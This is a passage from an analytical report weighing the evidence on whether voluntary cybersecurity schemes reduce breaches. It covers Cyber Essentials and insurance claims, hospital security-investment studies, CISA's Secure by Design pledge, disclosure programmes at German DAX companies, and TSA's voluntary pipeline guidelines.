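In the same example, selection alone does not produce the full 92% difference. Certified firms would have to claim at 0.4% rather than 1.5%, so certification would also need to cut their claims by 73%. Raising the careless firms' claim rate would not close the gap either. If 90% of certified firms and 20% of uncertified firms are careful, the difference cannexceed 87.5%, however often the careless firms claim. Selection could account for the whole 92% only if hardly any careless firms got certified, and the Plus firms that patched only the sampled machines suggest that some do.

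If the 92% figure is accurate, either the certificate has some effect or the two groups of policyholders differ in other ways, such as how readily they claim. The certificate seems likely to have some effect, given the controls it requires, but the figure is compatible with a large effect, a modest one, or conceivably none.

### Tests of the controls themselves

Two technical studies by Such and colleagues, which Pye Tait summarises, provide separate evidence that the five controls work when a firm applies them. In the 2015 study, the researchers took 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet and worked out what would happen to each with and without the controls. The controls dealt with 99% of them, and without the controls none were dealt with. The 2019 study looked at 20 small and medium-sized firms in four sectors and found 137 vulnerabilities that applied to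 at least one of them. The controls fully dealt with 69%, partly dealt with 29%, and did nothing about 1.5%.

These results make it plausible that certified firms are safer. Two of the five controls, configuration and updating, also largely overlap with the measures that performed best in Woods and Seymour's review of real incidents. However, the lower figure, 69% rather than 99%, comes from the study of actual businesses. Both studies also compare having the controls with having none, whereas many uncertified firms already have some or all of them. Neither study covers attacks that need no vulnerability, such as voice phishing, or shows how many firms apply the controls because of the certificate.

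### What would settle it

The most direct check would be to look at firms' claims in the years before they first certified. If they were already claiming far less often than other firms, selection explains much of the gap. If their claims fell after certification and those of similar firms did not, the certificate probably helped. The government knows which firms are certified and when they certified, but the check also needs incident records, which insurers hold. In the meantime, AIG or IASME could publish the number of policies and claims in each group, broken down by firm size and industry.

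A randomised trial would be better still, and the government has run a programme that could have been one. It paid for small organisations in vulnerable sectors, such as charities and law firms, to reach Plus level, and 554 had benefited according to the NCSC's brochure. If the government had chosen recipients at random from a larger pool of applicants, it could have compared them with the applicants it didn't choose. At the 5% claim rate from the example, 554 uncertified organisations would make about 28 claims a year, and a 70% reduction would leave about eight. A difference that big would be detectable within a year or so, but detecting a smaller one would require a larger programme.

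Without a trial, the best evidence would come from firms that certified because somebody else insisted, since they are less likely than volunteers to have been unusually careful beforehand. St James's Place, a large British pensions and life company, asked the more than 2,800 independent businesses in its partner network to get Cyber Essentials Plus. Matthew Smith, its divisional director of cyber security, says in the NCSC's brochure that security incidents have since fallen by around 80%, which he links directly to the scheme's controls and good practice.

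This is better evidence than the insurance figure, because it follows one network over time and covers firms that had little choice about certifying. But it is a customer's testimonial in a promotional brochure. The company gives no counts or dates, does not define an incident, and may have introduced other measures at the same time. Companies also tend to impose requirements like this after an unusually high number of incidents, and the number often falls again without any intervention. The partners had to reach Plus level, at which an assessor tests the systems, so the result may not apply to the two-thirds of certificates that are basic only.

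Other customers have been less sure that certification reduces incidents. In an evaluation published by Clark's department, only 8% of members had noticed a fall in incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% found it too difficult to tell. The same day, Clark told her audience that organisations which require certification from third parties "experience fewer third party cyber incidents".

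More firms will soon need Cyber Essentials because a company they work with requires it, as St James's Place's partners did. In April 2026 the government launched a Cyber Resilience Pledge, whose signatories promise to make cyber security a board responsibility and to require Cyber Essentials in their supply chains (CyberSmart, *2026 Mid-Year Cyber Review*, 2026). CyberSmart, a founding signatory, suggests watching whether certification rises among small suppliers, which would measure adoption. To measure the effect on security incidents, signatories would have to start counting their suppliers' incidents before the requirement takes effect.

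## Hospitals: when security spending reduces breaches

Researchers have much of the evidence for American hospitals that nobody has published for firms with Cyber Essentials. They know which security technology thousands of hospitals used each year, and they can match it to public records of breaches. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, describe technology data this detailed as almost unique to the industry. Some of this research concludes that security investment works better when a hospital chooses it than when a law requires it. That would be a strong argument for voluntary frameworks, but the figures in the papers support this conclusion less clearly than the summaries suggest.

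### Good records and a legal minimum

Angst and colleagues took the technology records from an annual survey by the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society, an industry body. Their sample grew from 3,998 hospitals in 2005 to 5,882 in 2013, or about 80% of all hospitals in the country.

Federal law requires hospitals to report breaches to the health department, which posts the details of any that affect more than 500 people (Dolezel, Beauvais and colleagues, 2023, *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches*). Before this requirement began in 2009, disclosure laws varied by state, and researchers relied on lists compiled by volunteers and privacy groups. Much of the data in the main studies comes from those earlier years, so it covers only the breaches that became public.

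Hospitals also have to meet a legal minimum under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The rule requires them to protect patient data but names no particular technology, and each hospital decides which measures are reasonable and appropriate. For example, a hospital could forgo encryption if its own risk analysis did not justify it. The studies therefore compare hospitals that all had to meet the minimum but chose how much more to do, when to do it and how thoroughly. This means they do not test a purely voluntary scheme.

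Many organisations did not meet even the minimum. Dolezel and colleagues cite federal audits from 2016 and 2017, which found that 86% of health organisations had not done an in-depth risk analysis and 94% had not managed their risks adequately.

### Investing before a breach or after one

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied whether it matters if an organisation invests in security before a security failure (proactive investment) or after one (reactive investment). Their data covered 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

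They used a Cox hazard model, a method common in medical studies of survival. The hazard is the chance that an organisation has a failure at a given moment, provided it has not had one yet. The model starts from a baseline hazard that all organisations share and multiplies it by a factor that depends on their characteristics:

hazard at time t = baseline at time t × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here each x is a characteristic, such as the amount invested, and exp(β) is its hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.9 means that each extra unit of x is associated with a 10% lower hazard at any time. Organisations that have no failure by the end of the study still provide information, because the model counts the years they went without one.

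The paper's appendix gives hazard ratios for a version of the analysis that measures investment in estimated dollars. Kwon and Johnson report that it agrees with their main analysis, which counts security controls. Each unit of proactive investment had a ratio of 0.960, so it went with a 4% lower hazard. Reactive investment had a ratio of 0.998, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Where a law put pressure on the organisation, the ratio for proactive investment rose by a factor of 1.032, to about 0.991. Ten units of proactive investment would then go with a hazard about 34% lower without legal pressure, but only 9% lower with it. (The appendix does not say how many dollars make a unit.)

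This is the main evidence that voluntary investment works better than compelled investment. One explanation, from Temple University's summary, is that an organisation under a mandate may concentrate on complying instead of analysing the threats it faces.

However, the same model has a hazard ratio of 0.212 for the law itself, meaning that among organisations with no security investment, legal pressure was associated with a 79% lower hazard. This advantage shrinks as proactive investment grows and disappears at about 48 units. So an extra dollar seems to achieve less where a law applies, but organisations under the law may well have fewer failures in total. The same pattern would appear if the law had already pushed everyone into the most useful measures, so that further spending achieved less. The estimate for the law should also be treated with caution, because states that passed such laws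 may have differed in other ways, and few organisations may have invested nothing.

A more basic problem with comparing proactive and reactive investment is that an organisation can invest reactively only after a failure, so the reactive investors are by definition a group with a worse record. Organisations that invest unprompted may also be better run in ways that a survey of their software would not show. In another version of the model, proactive investment was associated with a 94% lower hazard in the absence of legal pressure, even after controlling for the total amount invested. Timing alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Kwon and Johnson do include a statistical correction for self-selection, but this correction depends on correctly modelling why some organisations invest early.

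Johnson's (2013) blog post for hospital managers, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, called proactive investment "a win-win" because it lowered costs and protected patients. This is reasonable advice, since few managers would prefer to wait for a breach, but the data do not fully support the claim that proactive investment caused these benefits.

### Sorting hospitals into two hidden groups

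Angst and colleagues started from a puzzle: hospitals kept spending more on security, and breaches kept getting more frequent. They suspected that some hospitals were symbolic adopters, which had taken on the technology mainly for show. Nobody can observe this directly across thousands of hospitals, so they inferred it with a growth mixture model, in these steps:

1. For each hospital and year from 2005 to 2013, they recorded whether there had been a breach. They found 938 cases.
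2. They averaged the number of security technologies that each hospital had over the period, counting everything from firewalls to fingerprint readers equally.
3. They assumed that hospitals belonged to one of two hidden groups, each with its own starting level of breach risk and its own trend.
4. Software then searched for the pair of paths that best fitted the breach records, and estimated each hospital's probability of belonging to each group.
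5. Finally, they tested which traits predicted membership, and used the theory of symbolic adoption to interpret the groups.

Within each group, the model has the form:

log-odds of a breach = (a + b × technologies) + (c + d × technologies) × years since 2005

The log-odds are a rescaled probability. b measures how security technology relates to the starting risk, and d measures how it relates to the trend. Both can differ between the groups.

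Angst and colleagues used "symbolic" for the group whose risk climbed steeply and "substantive" for the other group. Their estimates do not support the description in their introduction of security investments as "effective in preventing data breaches for substantive adopters only". A positive number in the table means that more technology was associated with more breaches.

| Group | Link with risk in 2005 (b) | Link with yearly trend (d) |
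|---|---|---|
| All hospitals together | 0.34 (p < 0.01) | 0.02 (p = 0.10) |
| Substantive | 0.38 (p < 0.01) | 0.02 (p = 0.15) |
| Symbolic | −0.12 (p = 0.52) | 0.06 (p = 0.05) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none. More technology was not associated with a falling trend in breaches in either group, and Angst and colleagues list their prediction of a fall among substantive adopters as "Not Supported". They are more careful in their discussion section than in their introduction, and there describe the benefit of substantive adoption as preventing losses rather than improving performance.

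Even that may overstate the technology's benefit. For 2013, the formula's estimates imply that each extra security technology was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of a breach in the substantive group and 1.4 times in the symbolic group. The substantive group's advantage comes from a and c, the parts of the formula that do not involve technology. Something about those hospitals kept their risk down, but the model does not link it to their security spending.

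### How far to trust the labels

The model formed the groups from breach histories, so we should expect one group to have a worse history than the other. The separate test of traits could support the label "symbolic". Angst and colleagues used theory to predict seven traits of symbolic adopters, and six of the predictions held. The exception was teaching hospitals, which they had expected to neglect technology in favour of training and research. The table shows these results beside the raw correlation between each trait and breaches.

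| Trait | Odds of being in the "symbolic" group | Correlation with breaches |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 83 times as high | +0.10 |
| Faith-based | 2.0 times | +0.02 |
| Twice as old | 1.4 times | −0.07 |
| Ten more hospitals in its health system | 0.84 times | +0.21 |
| Twice as many beds | 0.72 times | +0.28 |
| Ten points higher on an index of technology adoption | 0.51 times | +0.25 |
| Teaching hospital | 0.15 times | +0.22 |

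Hospitals with any of the last four traits were less likely to count as symbolic, yet they had more breaches. The two columns can differ because the first adjusts the traits for one another and concerns how risk changes over time. Even so, the labels are a poor guide to which hospitals suffer breaches. Dolezel and colleagues nevertheless summarise the paper as finding that older, smaller, for-profit, non-academic and faith-based hospitals were more likely to have a breach. Their own analysis of 1,032 counties suggests that large institutions are more at risk, since the odds of a breach were highest where hospitals had heavy inpatient workloads or were medical centres.

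*Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* shows a similar pattern. Hospitals that had a breach averaged 349 beds, compared with 225 for the others, and 61% were teaching hospitals, compared with 7% of the others. They also had about three times as much capital invested in health IT.

The symbolic group must also be small. In 2013 the model's predicted chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group than in the substantive one, but only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year. If both figures are right, the symbolic group contained at most about 6% of hospitals. The sorting was also uncertain, since the hospitals that the model placed in this group had, on average, an 80% probability of belonging there.

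Another difficulty is how Angst and colleagues counted the 938 breaches. When a health system had a breach, they counted one for every hospital in it, because over three-quarters of the hospitals used an electronic index that identifies all the patients in their health system. This choice greatly affects the count. For 2005 to 2010, they counted 515 hospitals with breaches, while Kwon and Johnson found 234 in the same databases. It also means that a few incidents at big chains could drive the results. Between 2005 and 2007, the yearly count rose from 9 to 202 and fell back to 37, which looks more like the effect of breaches at a few large chains than a change in hospitals' behaviour. The very large figure for for-profit hospitals may have the same cause.

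Symbolic adoption probably happens in hospitals, as it did at some Cyber Essentials firms, but the paper is weak evidence of how common it is or how much harm it does.

### Why more security can go with more breaches

Miller and Tucker followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008 and also found that breaches rose with security technology. In a simple comparison, hospitals with encryption software were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a publicised breach in a given year. The gap fell to 0.6 points when they allowed for size, finances and other hospital characteristics, and to 0.4 points when they added the hospital's other computer systems. Two-thirds of the gap therefore arose because larger and more computerised hospitals were more likely to buy encryption and also had more data to lose. The remaining 0.4 points is still sizeable against an average risk of 1.9% a year.

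Miller and Tucker used differences between state laws to try to remove the rest of the selection effect. Some states excused organisations from telling customers about a breach if the data was encrypted, which gave hospitals there another reason to buy encryption software. Encryption was still associated with more breaches. This method works only if nothing else affecting breaches changed when those states passed their laws, which is plausible but hard to prove.

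They suggest that staff became careless with equipment they believed was safe. In August 2006 a thief took a laptop containing the records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's vehicle in Detroit. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. The annual survey would have recorded that hospital as using encryption, since it asked only whether a hospital had the software, not how staff used it.

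The effect of security spending also depends on the kind of breach. Most breaches in Miller and Tucker's data involved lost equipment, theft or fraud, and only eight involved hackers. A firewall doesn't protect the data on a stolen laptop. Hospitals today worry much more about ransomware, so results from that period may not apply to the controls that matter now.

Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about new security products attracts hackers, or that the products signal that a hospital has valuable data. They also tested whether breaches were causing the spending, by comparing technology in one year with breaches in later years and vice versa, and their results barely changed. They could not rule out that the technologies helped hospitals detect more breaches, since they counted intrusion detection systems among them. Kwon and Johnson counted fewer technologies, leaving out fingerprint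 readers, iris scanners, spyware filters and single sign-on, which may be one reason the two papers disagree about whether security investment helps.

Outside healthcare, *Where is IT in Information Security?* studied 260 listed American companies over eight years and found that investment in security measures alone may not prevent breaches, and that companies also need greater awareness of security. This fits the Detroit case and Woods and Seymour's point about implementation.

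### Compliance helps weaker hospitals more

Even if compulsion weakens the effect of investment on average, it may still help some hospitals. An early paper, *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2011), used a telephone survey of managers at 250 healthcare organisations. The managers rated their organisation's compliance with three sets of rules on a scale of 1 to 7 and reported its breaches. Organisations with higher compliance ratings did not have significantly better security.

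Two years later, Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, grouped 243 hospitals by the maturity of their security operations. Compliance again made no difference to breaches at mature hospitals, but it significantly improved security at immature ones. The obvious explanation is that mature hospitals were already doing most of what the regulation required, while immature ones were not. Kroll (2014), the security company that supplied the survey data, likewise said that compliance improved protection "among the worst hospitals".

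This evidence is limited because managers judged their own compliance, and hospitals with immature security are also more likely to miss a breach. Even so, the finding matters for voluntary schemes, because the organisations most likely to volunteer are those that already take security seriously, and compliance did least for them in this survey.

A later federal programme provides a better test because researchers can compare hospitals before and after they made a promise. The government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records if they attested to "meaningful use" of them. The attestation also covered security. Under the 2019 rules from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, a hospital had to answer "YES" to having reviewed its security risks and corrected the deficiencies it found. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that attested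 to the first stage of the standards with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how breaches changed in the two groups. This method removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups, but not of differences that emerge over time.

Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement in the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation was not linked to malicious breaches by insiders. The early rise in accidents might reflect staff learning new record systems, or hospitals noticing more mistakes. Because the attestation covered the record systems as well as their security, we cannot credit all these changes to the security promise. But the study's design is much stronger than a comparison of members with non-members, and the results suggest that an attestation tied to money can change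 outcomes, at least for a while.

Joining a health information exchange, a network through which hospitals share patient records, may have a larger effect. Temple University's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* summarises a study by Sunil Wattal and colleagues of more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015. Joining an exchange cut the likelihood of a breach by 35% and led hospitals to adopt more security applications. The reduction was larger in states with laws on the security of exchanges. These laws seem to have strengthened the effect of a hospital's own decision to join, the opposite of what Kwon and Johnson found in 2014 for proactive investment. The two studies measured different laws and decisions, so they don't contradict each other, but together they make it hard to claim that compulsion generally undermines voluntary effort.

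### What hospitals report about the NIST framework

None of these studies measures the effect of the NIST framework. The most recent figures on its use come from a benchmarking study by KLAS Research and several healthcare bodies, described in The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Organizations Struggling to Shift from Reactive to Proactive Cybersecurity*. Between September and December 2024, 69 healthcare providers and insurers reported how much of the framework they covered. Average coverage was 85% for responding to incidents and 78% for recovering from them, but 64% for governance and for identifying risks. Coverage was lowest for managing assets (53%) and supply-chain risk (52%). The same organisations covered only 31% of NIST's separate framework for managing the risks of AI.

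The low score for managing assets is worrying because an organisation that does not know what equipment it has will struggle to patch it or take it off the internet. Organisations may find it easier to write a plan for responding to an attack than to keep an inventory of every device in a hospital.

The survey covered only 69 organisations, and they chose to answer questions about their own security, so the average hospital probably does worse. Nobody checked their answers. The HIPAA Journal says that following such frameworks "can translate into fewer security breaches", but it gives no breach figures. It also reports that organisations using the NIST framework as their main one had smaller increases in cyber insurance premiums. This is more informative than another opinion survey because insurers have a financial reason to judge risk accurately, but an insurer could be rewarding a well-run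 hospital that happens to use the framework.

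## The Secure by Design pledge: public promises by software makers

In May 2024 CISA launched the Secure by Design pledge for companies that make software. CISA's Performance Goals, by contrast, are for organisations that run software, such as hospitals. A hospital can patch its software promptly, but the maker controls how many flaws the software contains when it arrives. The pledge had 68 signatories at launch and 248 six months later.

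In the blog post *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, compared today's software to cars before seat belts, when people blamed drivers for harm that better design would have prevented. Working through software makers is attractive because one change to a product can protect all its customers, including those with no security staff. But the maker pays for the change, while its customers suffer most of the damage from flaws.

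### What the companies promised

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* sets seven goals, and signatories promise "a good-faith effort to work towards the goals" over the following year. Each company decides how to meet the goals and how to demonstrate that it has done so. It may start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence".

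Under the pledge, a company that makes measurable progress should document it publicly within a year of signing. Companies that don't make measurable progress are only encouraged to tell CISA what they tried and what got in the way, so they could report nothing publicly without breaking the pledge.

Some of this looseness came from negotiation. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's original version contained firmer commitments and industry executives pushed back. Cable, who helped lead the programme as a senior technical adviser at CISA, said the agency had needed goals that companies "felt comfortable committing to".

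The goals differ a great deal in how much an outsider can check:

| Goal | What outsiders can see | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Whether a policy exists and what it promises | How the company treats the reports it receives |
| Publish complete records of flaws | Whether each published record is complete | Whether the company has kept other serious flaws to itself |
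| Increase multi-factor login | Whether a product requires it | How many customers use it |
| Get customers to install patches | Whether a product updates itself by default | How many customers are up to date |
| Give customers evidence of intrusions | Which logs customers get, and for how long | Whether the logs would capture a real attack |
| Reduce default passwords | Individual products that somebody buys and tests | The rest of the company's range |
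| Reduce whole classes of flaw | The flaws that the company publishes | The flaws that remain in its code |

In a disclosure policy, a company tells outside researchers how to report a flaw and promises not to sue them for looking for one. Publishing the policy within a year is the only goal with a fixed product and a fixed deadline. The records, known as CVEs, are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws, and a complete one includes a code for the kind of mistake that caused the flaw.

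Flaws belong to the same class when they have the same cause. In SQL injection, for instance, an attacker enters database commands where the software expects ordinary text, and a maker can prevent nearly all such attacks by handling database queries more safely throughout its code. CISA attributes the vast majority of exploited flaws to preventable classes like this one, so this is arguably the most important of the seven goals. It is also about the hardest to check, because CISA warns that a company working on it properly may publish more flaws at first, and a rising count could therefore mean either success or failure.

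In The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, an interview six months into the pledge, Cable divided the goals in much the same way. CISA could measure records and disclosure policies itself, but it had no single source of data on default passwords or classes of flaw, so it would rely on what companies published about those. A company that wants to show progress with little effort therefore has a reason to start with its records and disclosure policies.

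### Who reported back

Cable told The Record that "maybe 15 or so" concrete reports had each shown measurable progress, and that the results had exceeded expectations. Every signatory still had at least half its year left, so it was too early to call the small number a failure. But Bugcrowd, a signatory that sells vulnerability-disclosure services, complained of an "accountability gap" because many companies had shown no public progress, and suggested that lasting change might need regulation or procurement rules.

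CISA did not plan to remove companies that failed to report. Cable said that customers and the public should be able to see who had kept their promises, and that removing a company would hide its failure. CISA would publish a page linking to the companies' reports, and a company with no report after a year would stand out. Cable also hoped that a civil-society group would judge progress independently, because CISA did not want to be both the convener and the arbiter. CISA also intended to publish its own reports.

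CISA did publish the page, but it does not do what Cable described. In June 2025, a month after the first 68 companies reached their one-year deadline, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267, so about 4% of signatories had an entry. Even if all ten were among the first 68, they would make up only 15% of the companies whose deadline had passed.

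These percentages understate how many companies reported, because the page was incomplete. It omitted Google, which Easterly had singled out for praise, and Tenable and Trend Micro, which Bugcrowd credited with detailed public reports. Customers could not tell from the page whether a company had done nothing or CISA had not linked to its report. Without a complete list, Cable's argument for keeping silent companies on the pledge is much weaker.

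Neither the independent review nor CISA's own progress report seems to have appeared.

### What the companies did

The reports and interviews that do exist contain real changes. For each one, the question is whether the company would have made it anyway.

Microsoft has the longest list of changes, but some were under way or promised before the pledge. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* reports that Microsoft began requiring multi-factor login for its Azure, Entra and Intune cloud services in mid-October 2024. In late June 2024, it started publishing records for critical flaws in its cloud services, which the pledge does not require because Microsoft fixes those flaws itself. It had already been including the cause of each flaw in its other records since January, four months before the pledge. It had set out its plan to give customers more logs in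 October 2023, and promised that year to halve the time it took to fix cloud flaws.

Those earlier promises followed a 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. Congress was already pressing the company over access to logs. Microsoft later said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to work on security for 11 months, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). That figure measures effort rather than results, and a pledge with no penalty is unlikely to have caused an effort on that scale. The pledge is more likely to have influenced the decision to publish cloud flaws, because that decision came within weeks of the launch and Cable described it as part of a change in norms among the signatories.

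Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, reported the most striking figure. Since April 2024, nearly 700,000 customers had turned on multi-factor login for the first time, and in July the company began requiring it for administrator accounts. The count starts the month before the pledge, and the company did not say how many customers had enrolled earlier or how many still had not. Its security chief also said the company was already "well aligned" with the goals on the day it signed. The figure is good evidence that a software maker can change the behaviour of many customers at once, but weak evidence that the pledge caused the company to do so.

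Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies, announced that by November 2025 it would block logins that use only a password. In 2024, before the announcement, criminals had used stolen passwords to take data from Snowflake customers whose accounts lacked multi-factor login. The company would have had a strong reason to act even without a pledge.

Fortinet, which sells firewalls and other security equipment, had already removed default passwords, published a disclosure policy and recorded the causes of its flaws before it signed the pledge. After signing, it turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices, which closely fits one of the pledge's goals. Its security chief said this had "measurably increased" the uptake of patches, but gave no figures.

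The clearest sign that the pledge changed a company's practice comes from Okta, which provides login services. Its security chief told The Record that 91% of its customers' administrators used multi-factor login, and the company set a target of 100% for administrators of its main product for employers. The security chief also said that in making the commitment, Okta had found exceptions to some of its default settings, which it intended to close. Some Cyber Essentials firms also discovered gaps this way. However, Okta had other reasons to look for gaps, because hackers had broken into its customer-support system in October 2023.

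Sophos, another security company, said at six months that it had achieved the "core requirements" of all seven goals. In July 2025, according to Bright Defense, it said it had made progress but had not fully realised every goal. Both statements can be true because the pledge does not define when a company has finished. Sophos deserves some credit for the second statement, and for giving dates for several planned features, which let customers check whether it delivered them.

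The pledge probably brought forward some changes and made others public, but it is hard to find one that clearly would not have happened without it. Cable claimed only that the pledge helped companies make incremental improvements faster than before. Testing that would require the companies' timetables from before they signed, which are private.

These companies are also not typical signatories, because they had large security teams and were willing to talk to a reporter. Many of the others on CISA's list are small, and many sell security products, so their customers expect them to take security seriously. Little-known makers of badly written software had little reason to join. A Trend Micro executive told The Record that the signatories were "a very small fraction" of the world's developers.

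### After the organisers left

Cable left CISA at the end of the Biden administration, and the other two leaders of the programme, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported about 300 signatories at that point. In March 2025, BSA, a software trade group, had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not name the pledge. CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve". One person familiar with the project told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA might renew the pledge without giving it enough resources.

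That prediction looks roughly right. CISA has archived its launch announcement, but companies can still sign the pledge. By July 2026 it had 367 signatories, according to Bright Defense, a security company that sells reviews of software suppliers. CISA had planned to make the pledge stricter in its second year by requiring signatories to eliminate certain bad practices, but Bright Defense still described the original seven goals. The number of signatories kept growing after the people who had run the programme left, which suggests that signing had little to do with expecting scrutiny.

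Failing to keep the pledge may still hurt a company. In August 2024 CISA published a guide that encourages software buyers to question suppliers about security, and a buyer can ask a signatory what it changed. But companies choose their own measures and starting points, so their reports are hard to compare.

There is also no measure of whether the pledge has made software safer. CISA's review of software flaws in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited flaws belonged to "stubborn" types, which have appeared on a list of the 25 most dangerous types nearly every year since 2019. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, concludes that too many vendors have moved too slowly. That may be true, but the figure does not test the pledge, because it does not separate signatories from other companies and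 much of the software in use was written before anyone signed.

In November 2026 Lord and Zabierek started a nonprofit to carry on the work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). In their launch post, they say they will measure the state of software security, but they do not mention assessing the pledge (Zabierek and Lord, 2026, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*). As the pledge's former leaders, they would not be the independent judges Cable had in mind.

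### Germany's largest companies

Evidence from outside the pledge offers a useful comparison for one of the seven goals. In *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025) checked whether the 40 companies in Germany's main stock index gave outsiders a way to report security flaws. They checked in spring 2023 and again in January 2025, as EU rules on the subject approached. They looked for disclosure programmes, which set out what researchers may test and how to report what they find, and for "security.txt" files, which give a security contact at a standard address on a company's website.

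| Of the 40 companies | Spring 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure programme | 19 | 29 |
| Contact file | 10 | 35 |
| At least one of the two | 20 (50%) | 37 (92.5%) |

This is a large change in under two years, and the researchers observed it directly rather than relying on what companies said. But of the 17 companies that went from nothing to something, seven published only the contact file, which takes very little work. A file with just an email address would not meet the American pledge's goal, because a signatory's policy must also authorise testing, rule out legal action against security researchers who act in good faith and allow them to publish what they find.

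Two EU measures were on their way, the NIS2 Directive on network security and the Cyber Resilience Act on digital products. Germany had not yet written NIS2 into national law, and companies still had at least 21 months to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, so these measures could have affected adoption only if companies acted in anticipation. Neef and colleagues say in their summary that legal obligations drive adoption, and later that legal certainty appears to be the most effective motivator.

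The evidence for this is thin, since only eight companies answered the questionnaire. Six mentioned better security as a benefit and two mentioned legal compliance. One of those two had launched its programme more than 11 years earlier, so the new rules cannot have prompted it. The other is a convincing case because it said its primary goal was to comply with the two EU measures, and it had put up a contact file while still building a full programme.

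Neef and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine what caused the overall rise. Their own enquiries might have contributed, since they wrote to all 40 companies about disclosure in 2023 and had no uncontacted group for comparison. The contact file was also a new standard, published in 2022, and some companies would have adopted it eventually anyway.

Even so, three researchers checked 40 companies on this goal with little more than a web browser, and somebody could do the same for the pledge. The first 68 signatories joined on the same day, and hundreds of other companies joined later or not at all. Archived web pages would show which companies had a disclosure policy before and after that date, and the public catalogue of flaws would show how complete their records were. If the early signatories improved sooner than the later ones, the pledge probably had some effect on the two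 goals that are easiest to check. Cable said in 2024 that CISA was already collecting both kinds of data.

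## US pipelines: from voluntary guidelines to binding orders

CISA could not make software companies keep their pledge. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens airline passengers, had more power over pipelines but for many years chose not to use it. According to GAO, TSA has been responsible for pipeline security since 2001, and a 2007 law allowed the government to issue binding rules if it saw fit. Federal regulators approved mandatory cybersecurity standards for the electricity grid in 2008, but TSA relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines until May 2021. That month a ransomware attack closed a pipeline that carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, and TSA issued its first binding order three weeks later.

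### Guidelines and invited reviews

TSA started reviewing pipeline companies' security in 2003. It told Congress in *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021) that it wanted to learn firsthand what measures the companies had in place and to build working relationships with their security staff. It published guidelines in 2011 and revised them in March 2018, with advice from the industry, to include most of the NIST framework.

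Companies could also accept two kinds of review. In a corporate review, TSA staff compared a company's policies with the guidelines. In a facility review, they inspected sites that the company itself had identified as critical. Neither involved a close look at computer networks. TSA did not do a detailed cybersecurity assessment of a pipeline until December 2018, according to Stars and Stripes' *Colonial hack exposed government's light-touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021). It then introduced the "validated architecture design review", which examines how a company builds and connects its networks.

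GAO published an audit of the pipeline programme in the same month. All ten operators it interviewed said they had implemented the guidelines that applied to them, and TSA officials said that no company had ever declined a corporate or facility review. But the ten were not a random sample, and each had decided for itself which guidelines applied. Only five called the guidelines at least somewhat effective, and four gave no opinion.

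TSA had very few people to do the reviews. Its pipeline branch had 14 staff in the 2013 fiscal year, one in 2014 and six in each of the next four years. It completed no corporate reviews in 2014, which officials blamed on a reorganisation and budget cuts that restricted travel. By July 2018 it had completed 23 reviews for the year, enough to cover the 100 most important pipeline systems about every two years. Even then, six of the ten operators thought a lack of cybersecurity expertise might limit what TSA's reviewers could assess.

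TSA also had little idea whether the reviews changed anything, because for five years it had not tracked whether companies acted on the recommendations from corporate reviews. GAO had told TSA in 2010 to do this tracking, and in 2012 had closed its own recommendation as implemented.

### Operators decided what was critical

TSA inspected only the sites that operators reported as critical, so a company that reported none would have no facility reviews. GAO's most worrying finding was that the operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had reported none. That was about 38% of the 90 systems for which TSA had data.

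There are two explanations for this, and both may be true. TSA officials said that operators knew their own systems best, and that those reporting no critical sites had enough spare capacity to cope with losing any one site. They also said they had questioned these companies closely. However, three of the ten operators told GAO that some companies might be taking advantage of unclear criteria. Their claim is second-hand, but the criteria were certainly unclear. One criterion was whether damage to a site could cause "mass casualties or significant health effects", with no indication of how many casualties that meant. An operator that wrote its own, clearer criteria found two more critical sites.

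TSA could have reduced the problem by defining its terms or by choosing some sites itself. It updated the criteria in April 2021, more than two years after the audit and one month before the attack.

### The review that Colonial postponed

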